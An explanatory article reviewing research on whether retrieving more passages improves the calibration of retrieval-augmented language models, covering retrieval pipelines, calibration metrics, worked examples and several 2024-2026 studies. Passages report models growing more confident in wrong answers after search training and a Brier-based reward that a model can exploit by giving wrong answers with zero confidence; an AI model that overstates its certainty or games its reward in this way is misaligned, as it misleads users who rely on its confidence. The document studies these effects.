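# Does retrieving more evidence make retrieval-augmented language models better calibrated?

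## How retrieval-augmented models answer, and how their confidence is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), passages from a document collection or the web are added to a language model's prompt, the text it continues, to help it answer. Without retrieval, a model has only the information stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. This information becomes outdated and is hard to inspect. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they connected a model with 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Chatbots that search the web before answering use the same principle.

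A person who gets such an answer has to decide how far to rely on it, and a confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the model is right. Whether more retrieval improves that match depends on what counts as more evidence and how confidence is measured, so both need to be defined first.

### One question, step by step

*HotpotQA* (2018), by Yang, Qi and colleagues, is a set of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. One is about a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of its album *Apple*. The correct answer is the name of his former band, Malfunkshun.

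Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its search service for developers, lists a default passage length of 800 tokens (words or fragments of words), with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before it. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

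The encoder also turns the question, or query, into a vector, and the retriever ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with three sample sentences and a query about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 ranks first, with a similarity of 65%, even though it shares no words with the query. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake gets 28%, although it has the most word overlap with the query. Word overlap is still useful, especially for rare names like Mother Love Bone. The AI company Anthropic describes a standard pipeline that searches by both vectors and word overlap, merges the two rankings and removes duplicates.

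*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes that similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. Many systems therefore pass the best candidates to a reranker, a slower model that scores each one against the question more carefully, and keep perhaps three to five. The number of passages the model finally receives at once is called the passage count, k. OpenAI's service returns up to ten results by default and up to fifty on request. None of these steps checks whether the passages contain the answer, and unless the developer sets a minimum score, the system returns the top k however poor they are.

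For the Mother Love Bone question, the model needs two passages. According to the article on the band, its frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before *Apple* was due out. The article on an album called *Return to Olympus* identifies Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun. Both are supporting passages, meaning that they contain evidence for the correct answer. In one of their two test settings, Yang and colleagues shuffle the two supporting passages together with eight distractors, which look relevant to the question but do not support the correct answer, so k is ten. A live search could also return a contradicting passage (one that supports a wrong answer), such as a fan page that puts Wood in some other band. Many papers call supporting passages "gold" and contradicting passages "counterfactual". *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those terms and adds a class for passages unrelated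 to the question. Researchers use a separate term, sufficient context, for passages that together are enough to settle the answer.

The program now pastes the k passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes an answer and, if the prompt requests it, a confidence. Liu and colleagues put the whole procedure in one line:

$$(\hat{a}, \hat{c}) = f(q, R(q, D))$$

Here q is the query, D is the document collection, R is the retriever that picks k passages from D, f is the language model, â is its answer, and ĉ is its confidence.

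The original design was different in a way that matters for confidence. The model of Lewis and colleagues processed the question with one passage at a time. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The retriever gave each passage a weight, p(z | x). Each extra passage had its own term in the answer's probability, so anyone could see how much it counted. When all k passages are in one prompt, no such formula determines how an extra passage changes the model's confidence, so researchers have to measure the effect.

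### What "more evidence" can mean

The simplest way to give a model more evidence is to raise k. OpenAI's web search tool has a roughly similar setting, called search context size, which controls how much material from the search results the model has available before it answers. The retriever returns passages in order of score, so raising k from five to twenty adds fifteen passages that it ranked below the first five. The larger set is more likely to contain both articles about Andrew Wood, but it is also likely to contain more distractors.

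More evidence can also mean more retrieval rounds, each adding to the evidence already collected. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents (language models that plan and run their own searches), contrasts this with one-shot RAG. At each step the agent can reason, send a new query or answer, and its final answer draws on everything it has collected. For example, a first search for Mother Love Bone and *Apple* would turn up Andrew Wood's name, which the agent could then use to search for his earlier bands and find the answer, Malfunkshun. The number of rounds varies with the task. In its *Web search tool* documentation, Anthropic puts it at one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt that has an agent search over many turns, refine each query based on earlier results, stop only when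 the evidence is comprehensive, and then give an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%.

Unlike the passages from a single search, each round of retrieval depends on the one before it. If the first search had pointed to the wrong musician, the second would have fetched passages about that person, adding evidence without bringing the model any closer to Malfunkshun.

Retrieved passages may not come from independent sources. Ten passages can come from ten publishers who each checked the facts, or from ten websites that copied one press release. Splitting documents into passages also produces repetition. With OpenAI's default settings, five neighbouring passages overlap, so they put 4,000 tokens in the prompt but only 2,400 tokens of distinct text, all from the same file. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as a set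 of overlapping ones. For the ten copies of a press release, it is close to one. The list of references under an answer does little to help readers estimate this number. OpenAI notes that its tool often consults more sources than it cites, and neither count shows how many of them are independent.

"Ten pieces of evidence" can mean ten passages from one search, ten retrieval rounds that each add one passage, or ten reports by unconnected authors. There is no reason to expect these to affect a model's confidence in the same way, so applying a result about one to the others requires further argument.

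### Where the confidence figure comes from

Stated confidence ("verbalized confidence" in the literature) is the model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) obtains it by prompting the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. The model might write the band name Malfunkshun and 0.9. It generates both token by token, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to a record of how often such answers were right.

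Token-probability confidence comes from a different place. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y of length T gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Long answers score lower on this measure simply because the product has more factors. Kim and Kang therefore take the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product. If a model splits Malfunkshun into three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88. For multiple-choice questions, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) divides each option's probability by the total for all the options and takes the highest result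 as the confidence. This makes the options add up to one, so an option with a low raw probability can still receive high confidence. If four options have raw probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the confidence is 0.5.

Kim and Kang stress that a token probability also depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer gets different scores after a bare question and after a prompt that asks for the model's confidence. Retrieval changes that text. A passage containing the word "Malfunkshun" can make those tokens more probable because the model can copy them, and a contradicting passage can make a wrong name more probable in the same way. A calibration study treats the probability of an answer's words as the probability that the answer is true in order to test how well the two match, although they are different quantities.

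Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users, and programs that act on a model's output, see only the generated text, so they depend on stated confidence and on hedges in the wording. Token probabilities matter for people who analyse or train models, or who build systems with access to these probabilities. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a claim that retrieval "raises confidence" is incomplete unless the measure is named.

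Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. The model can say that it is abstaining, or a surrounding program can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold works as intended only if confidence matches accuracy. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) gives the example of an agent that commits to an answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.7. If its answers with confidence near 0.75 are right only half the time, the rule lets through far more errors than its designer intended.

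Common scoring rules also discourage abstention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on earlier work, note that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

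### Calibration and the formulas for it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration can only be judged over a set of answers, and it is distinct from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

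Every measure below uses a confidence c and a label y for each answer i, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, after standardizing the spelling and format of both. That works for Malfunkshun, but the label can be wrong, because a reply that mentioned Malfunkshun only to reject it would also count as right.

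Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin B it takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B), and then it averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise it, so ECE alone does not show which problem a model has. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might produce two equally large groups of answers, one at 0.6 confidence with 80% correct and the other at 0.8 confidence with 60% correct. The ECE is 0.2 if the groups are in separate bins, but zero if they share a bin, because the two errors cancel.

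The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are again better. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 0.7 confidence scores 0.49, so more confident mistakes are penalized more heavily. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

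AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The plus marks a right answer and the minus a wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Papers often leave ties out of the formula, but the usual calculation, which uses averaged ranks as in *REHEARSE* (2025), includes them. Ties matter a lot when a model uses only a few distinct confidence values. If a model adds 0.1 to all its confidences, its AUROC does not change.

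The last measure, confidence when wrong, is the model's average confidence on the questions it answered incorrectly, which are the cases where a reader most needs a warning.

### A hundred questions

In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions twice, once with few retrieved passages and once with more, and always states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.7.

| | Thin retrieval | Deeper retrieval |
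|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9 | 50, of which 25 right | 90, of which 66 right |
| Answers at 0.7 | 50, of which 15 right | 10, of which 4 right |
| Accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With thin retrieval, 50% of the answers given at 0.9 confidence are right, as are 30% of those at 0.7. Both gaps are 0.4, so the ECE is 0.40. With deeper retrieval, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.733 = 0.167 for ninety answers and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for ten, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.167 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.18. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Deeper retrieval raised confidence by 8 points and accuracy by 30, so the ECE fell even though the model became more confident.

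In the Brier score for thin retrieval, the 25 right answers at 0.9 confidence add 0.01 each, and the 25 wrong ones add 0.81 each. At 0.7 confidence, the 15 right answers add 0.09 each, and the 35 wrong ones add 0.49 each. The total is 39, or 0.39 per question. With deeper retrieval, the total is 23.4.

With thin retrieval, the model makes 60 mistakes, 25 at 0.9 confidence and 35 at 0.7, so its average confidence when wrong is 47/60 = 0.78. Deeper retrieval halves the number of mistakes to 30, but the average rises to 25.8/30 = 0.86. This is because the extra evidence reduces the mistakes at 0.7 from 35 to 6, but those at 0.9 only from 25 to 24.

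AUROC compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one, counting ties as half. With thin retrieval there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 25 × 35 = 875 of them, and 1,150 are ties, so the AUROC is (875 + 575)/2,400 = 0.60. With deeper retrieval, the same calculation gives (396 + 804)/2,100 = 0.57. Both scores are poor, and the one for deeper retrieval is slightly worse.

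The Brier score improved anyway. When all the answers in a group share one confidence value, the score is exactly the squared calibration gap, plus a term A(1 − A) that depends only on overall accuracy A, minus a credit for sorting the answers into groups with different success rates. This gives 0.16 + 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.39 for thin retrieval and 0.034 + 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.234 for deeper retrieval. The credit for sorting is 0.01 both times, so all of the improvement comes from a smaller calibration gap and higher accuracy.

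The change helps users who accept every answer given at 0.9 confidence, because they now get 66 right answers and 24 wrong ones, where before they got 25 of each. Users who double-check every answer given at 0.7 used to catch 35 of the 60 errors, and now catch 6 of 30. Calibration has improved on average, but a larger share of the remaining errors now have 0.9 confidence. A paper that reported only ECE would show the improvement but not this drawback.

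ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. If the model with deeper retrieval had reported its accuracy, 0.7, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21, both better than in the table. Its AUROC would have been 0.5, so its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to check.

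There are three competing views of how retrieval affects calibration in real models. The first is that more evidence improves it, because models start out overconfident and the evidence raises their accuracy closer to their confidence. The second is that retrieval inflates confidence, because passages make an answer look well founded whether or not they support it. The third, based on research on human judgment, is that thin evidence causes overconfidence. On this view, people respond more to how one-sided the evidence is (its strength) than to how much of it there is (its weight), and models may do the same.

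## The case that more evidence improves calibration

Models are often wrong when they answer from memory. In an experiment by Chhikara, Mistral Small 4 answered 2,457 questions without retrieval and got 32% right, with an average stated confidence of about 76%. On the view that more evidence improves calibration, most of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from missing facts, which retrieval supplies. If the retrieved passages raise accuracy by more than they raise confidence, overconfidence shrinks, as in the invented example of 100 questions.

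There is a simple reason to expect this. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so Mistral's could rise by 24 points at most, while its accuracy had 68 points to gain. With c̄ for average confidence and A for accuracy, this puts a ceiling on the ECE of a model that is overconfident in every bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \bar{c} - A \le 1 - A$$

An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its share of wrong answers. If retrieval cuts that share from 68% to 24%, the model's ECE will be at most 24 points, however its confidence changes. Calibration can still get worse if the model was close to calibrated before retrieval, or if the passages raise its confidence without improving its accuracy much.

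### Evidence added in three rounds

Chhikara designed the experiment to compare rules for when an agent should stop retrieving, but it also shows how calibration changes after each retrieval round. It used 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, another set whose questions require facts from several passages. The models were Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download.

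For each question, Chhikara mixed the supporting passages marked in the dataset with distractors and divided them into three fixed batches, without using a search engine. The distractors were ranked by word overlap and vector similarity with the question, so those most likely to mislead the model came first. Each round added one batch to the prompt and kept the earlier ones. At every stage the model had to give a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions to lower its confidence when key facts were missing or in conflict. A smaller language model then judged each answer against the reference answers. Chhikara did not check those judgments against human ones.

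The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points, using the confidence exactly as the models stated it.

| | No retrieval | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 4** | | | | |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, MuSiQue | 10.6 | 34.4 | 41.2 | 54.9 |
| ECE, both datasets | 44.2 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 15.4 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | | | | |
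| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 51.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy, MuSiQue | 21.0 | 43.3 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| ECE, both datasets | 27.7 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | | | | |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 43.8 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 87.5 |
| Accuracy, MuSiQue | 13.1 | 35.2 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| ECE, both datasets | 25.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |

After three rounds, ECE had fallen by half for Qwen, by about two thirds for Mistral and by more than three quarters for GPT-OSS. The models also became more confident. If they were overconfident in nearly every bin, their average confidence was roughly their accuracy plus their ECE. By that estimate, Mistral's confidence rose from 76% to about 91%, while its accuracy over both datasets rose from 32% to 76%. Qwen's accuracy rose only slightly more than its confidence in the first round, by 26 points compared with roughly 23, so its ECE fell by only 3.5 points.

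Chhikara also counted how often a round changed whether an answer was correct. Averaged over the three models, 17.7% of all rounds turned a wrong answer into a right one and 3.6% did the reverse. A little under half of the answers were wrong before a round, so a round corrected about 40% of the wrong answers and made 6% or 7% of the right ones wrong.

### The round that changed nothing

The second round changed ECE by one point or less for every model. The reason may be how the passages were divided among the rounds, which Chhikara describes in an appendix. Each question's passages are listed with supporting passages and distractors alternating until one kind runs out. They are then assigned in order to rounds one, two, three, one, and so on. When a question has two supporting passages, they are first and third in the list, so they arrive in rounds one and three, and round two contains only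 distractors.

For HotpotQA, round two adds no supporting article. On a question like the one about Mother Love Bone, the model would see one of the two articles it needs in round one and the other in round three. Accordingly, HotpotQA accuracy fell in round two for all three models, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Some MuSiQue questions have a third supporting passage, which arrives in round two because it is fifth in the list, and MuSiQue accuracy rose in that round by 5 to 11 points. Chhikara reports ECE only for the two datasets combined, and three quarters of the questions are from HotpotQA, so calibration on MuSiQue may have improved even though the average stayed flat.

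The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than "more evidence improves calibration". Calibration improved in the rounds that added a supporting passage for every question, but stayed about the same in a round that, for most questions, only made the prompt longer.

Rising accuracy alone could also explain the falling ECE. If Mistral had ignored the evidence when setting its confidence and written 90% every time, the same answers would have given ECEs of about 58, 31, 30 and 14 points, much the same pattern as its actual ECEs. A drop in ECE is useful because it shows that the average confidence figure has become less misleading, but it does not show that the model lowers its confidence when the evidence is poor. Testing that would require AUROC.

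After round three, Mistral gave 2,293 of its 2,457 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in these answers averaged 93%, but only 79% were correct. The group included about 480 wrong answers, over four fifths of Mistral's remaining mistakes. GPT-OSS, given the same passages, gave 1,713 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them also averaged 93%, and 93% were correct. Only about a quarter of its remaining mistakes were in this group. High confidence was therefore a reliable guide to accuracy for GPT-OSS, but Mistral reported it for almost every answer.

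When accuracy rises faster than confidence, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated only until the two match. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that on biomedical questions, better retrieval raised accuracy but barely raised confidence, so the predictions became underconfident and calibration error rose slightly. Token probabilities can also lag behind accuracy. When Ozaki and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models medical documents containing supporting evidence, the probabilities of the answer options did not rise much.

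### Three passages against five

Chhikara's rounds change the amount of evidence and its content together. Liu and colleagues come closer to varying k alone. They tested four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on sets of three passages and later on sets of five. The two tests share two question sets: Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and Bamboogle, a small set of questions that take two steps to answer.

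With a plain prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence, all four models had lower ECE with five passages than with three on both Natural Questions and Bamboogle. Averaged over the two collections, ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.38 to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.42 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Two of these models were also tested with four passages on Natural Questions, and their ECE fell between the three- and five-passage results. Llama's was 0.47 with three passages, 0.39 with four and 0.37 with five. The differences between three and five passages are larger than the margins of error Liu and colleagues report, about 0.035 for Natural Questions and 0.08 for Bamboogle.

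This seems to support the first view, though how strongly depends on what was in the sets. Liu and colleagues built them by combining supporting passages with distractors, contradicting passages and unrelated passages that another language model had written, rather than by running a search. In the same paper, contradicting passages damaged calibration by far the most. If fewer of the five-passage sets contained a contradiction, or more of them contained a supporting passage, ECE would fall for that reason and not because there were more passages. Liu and colleagues describe the change only as an increase from three passages to five, so we can't tell whether the mix of passages also changed. Their tables also give no accuracy for the two conditions, so it is unclear whether the models got more answers right or became less confident.

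Averaged over the two collections, AUROC rose slightly with five passages for Llama and Qwen2.5 but fell for both DeepSeek models, in one case from 0.67 to 0.62. As with Mistral, average confidence moved closer to accuracy, but confidence did not generally distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

### Search and the confidence of climate scientists

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most striking result in favour of retrieval. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many findings in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 of these statements and had models predict them. Three educated people without climate expertise chose the right label 36.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without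 search and 89.3% with it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its tendency to choose labels that were too high shrank by almost two thirds.

The paper uses "confidence calibration" to mean how accurately a model reports scientists' confidence in a claim. A model that answers "low confidence" is describing the state of climate research, not giving the probability that its own answer is correct. Testing calibration in the sense used so far would require that probability as well, as in "medium, and I am 70% sure of that". The experiment shows that search helps models report how well established a scientific claim is. That is useful to readers, and it may be related to knowing when one's own answer is likely to be wrong, but the experiment does not test the connection.

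The 40-point gain is also suspiciously large, and some of it may come from models looking up the answers. The original reports are free to read online and give the label in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search for a statement could return the sentence with its label. Lacombe and colleagues discuss the risk that models saw the reports in training, but they describe no step that kept the reports out of the search results.

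### What changes with a live retriever

In Chhikara's experiment, every supporting passage is in the prompt by round three. A live retriever may miss some of them, and Chhikara acknowledges that the design can overstate how reliable retrieval is. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows how much this matters for accuracy. Dong, Qin and Shah gave the same model the same questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with passages from two sources. One was a small pool of candidates supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, which the system had to search. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of passages.

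| Questions and model | Source | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Pool | 54.1 | 77.7 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 54.1 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Pool | 23.7 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 23.7 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 68.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
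| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 34.8 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 | 34.6 |

The first passage from the pools alone raises accuracy by 24 to 38 points, which is the kind of gain the first view relies on. Five passages from the Wikipedia index raise the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, because they correct 14.7% of its answers but make 13.2% wrong that were right before. Five passages from the pool correct 33.7% and make only 3.7% wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model does worse on TriviaQA with any number of Wikipedia passages than with none, partly because it answered more questions correctly without passages, so more of its answers could become wrong.

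The argument from the ceiling on confidence fails in these cases. If accuracy stays flat, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated only by lowering its confidence. On TriviaQA, the larger model's accuracy falls by 11 points after one passage, so its confidence would also have to fall by 11 points just to keep the gap the same. Dong and colleagues measured confidence only before retrieval, so their results do not show whether it fell.

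Better retrievers would bring these numbers closer to those for the pools, but they also weaken the case for a high k. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares several retrievers and finds that accuracy keeps improving up to five documents with BM25, a standard word-overlap method. Accuracy peaks at around three documents with ColBERT, a stronger neural retriever, and at one or two with the paper's own retriever. The paper proposes that a good retriever usually puts the answer first, so later documents only dilute it. A weak retriever often misses the answer at first, so each further document is another chance to find it. If that is right, extra passages improve accuracy, and through it calibration, most in systems with the weakest retrievers.

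A direct test would vary k with a live retriever and report both confidence and accuracy at each value. A brief search found no such study. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) is typical of the studies it did find. It compares 3, 8 and 16 passages from several live retrievers and finds that the best number depends on the model, the dataset and the retriever. However, it scores only the answers and the evidence used, not the confidence.

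The nearest substitute is a comparison by Liu and colleagues between no retrieval and a live Wikipedia search that returned either three or five passages (the paper gives both numbers). They tested the same four small models on four question sets. Average ECE fell for every model. Across all four models, it fell from 0.59 without retrieval to 0.46 with BM25 and 0.49 with Contriever, a neural retriever. AUROC also rose, from 0.60 to 0.64 and 0.63 respectively, so the improvement did not come only from accuracy rising toward an unchanged level of confidence. This result applies only to stated confidence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval made ECE worse for most other ways of measuring a model's uncertainty.

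The gains were also uneven. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, retrieval left ECE unchanged or raised it in seven of eight comparisons. That fits the argument about room to improve, because guessing gets about half of these questions right, and three of the four models had an ECE of only 0.20 to 0.22 without retrieval. On the other three sets, where ECE started between 0.5 and 0.8, retrieval almost always lowered it, but confidence usually still differed from accuracy by 40 points or more.

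## The case that retrieval makes models more confident than they should be

A search engine nearly always returns results, even for a question about a person who never existed, and many of those results share words with the question. On the second view, retrieval hurts calibration because such results look like support and raise the model's confidence, and nothing lowers it again if they don't contain the answer.

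Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that retrieval makes models overconfident, and they contrast two kinds of tool to explain why. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information. Verification tools, such as a program that runs the model's code, give feedback on its work. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a useless search still returns passages. In their account, the model treats retrieving passages as if it had found the answer. It also treats the search itself as "due diligence" that justifies confidence, even when the passages are noisy or misleading.

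### Questions that every version got wrong

The main evidence is a pilot study of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. Xuan and colleagues tested it without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The versions that used search answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and those that used code solved mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the AIME, an American school competition.

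| | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions, confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA, confidence when wrong | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| **Running code** | | | |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
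| AIME 2024, confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| AIME 2025, confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| MATH-500, confidence when wrong | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model got more questions right with search, but it also became more confident in its mistakes. With code, its confidence when wrong fell on all three problem sets. Xuan and colleagues compared confidence in wrong answers only on questions that all three versions got wrong. That rules out the effect in the invented example of 100 questions, where average confidence in wrong answers rose because retrieval mostly corrected the less confident mistakes.

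The study is weaker as evidence about search in general. It covers one small model, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may change with size. Much of the increase in confidence also came with the training. On Natural Questions, prompting the model to search raised its confidence when wrong by 0.022, and reinforcement learning added another 0.047. The training rewarded correct answers but not accurate confidence, and they cite earlier work in which such rewards made calibration worse. Without a version that had the same training but no search, we can't separate the effect of search from that of training.

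The comparison between tools also mixes in a difference in task, since the search model was tested on trivia and the code-running model on mathematics. The code-running model was still badly calibrated after training, with an ECE of 0.69 on AIME 2024, about the same as the trained search model's 0.70 on HotpotQA.

### What sets the confidence after a search

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had search agents state their confidence after each retrieval round and again after answering. In all four models compared, the confidence stated after the last retrieval round had a lower ECE than the confidence stated after the answer, although the agents retrieved no new evidence in between.

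They then took runs that ended in a wrong answer and replaced the model's internal state at one token with the average state from runs that ended in a right answer. Doing this at the confidence figure from the last retrieval round raised the first digit of the final confidence by up to 0.36 on average. Doing it at the last token of the answer raised the digit by at most 0.07. This fits the idea that the model's confidence is largely settled before it answers. However, the earlier confidence figure was still in the prompt, so the model may have stayed close to a number it had already written.

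What the search returns also matters. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. They used a language model to sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Only 13% to 22% indicated there was no answer, probably because people mostly write about what is known.

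The six models in this test abstained on 16% to 20% of the questions when every classified document seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every one indicated that there was no answer. So searching does not by itself make a model answer. But searches rarely return a document indicating that the question can't be answered.

### A reward that scores confidence

If training contributes to the overconfidence, a different reward might reduce it. Xuan and colleagues started from a reward that earlier researchers had built on the Brier score. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, it is:

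$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2$$

λ sets the weight of confidence in the reward. At λ = 1, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid every penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of only 0.09 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training.

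Xuan and colleagues' own reward, which they call the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,[1 - (1-q)^2] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ are positive, so the reward is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. It still rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. If β₁ = β₂ = β, the formula is the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant, so it differs in substance from the Brier reward only when β₁ and β₂ differ.

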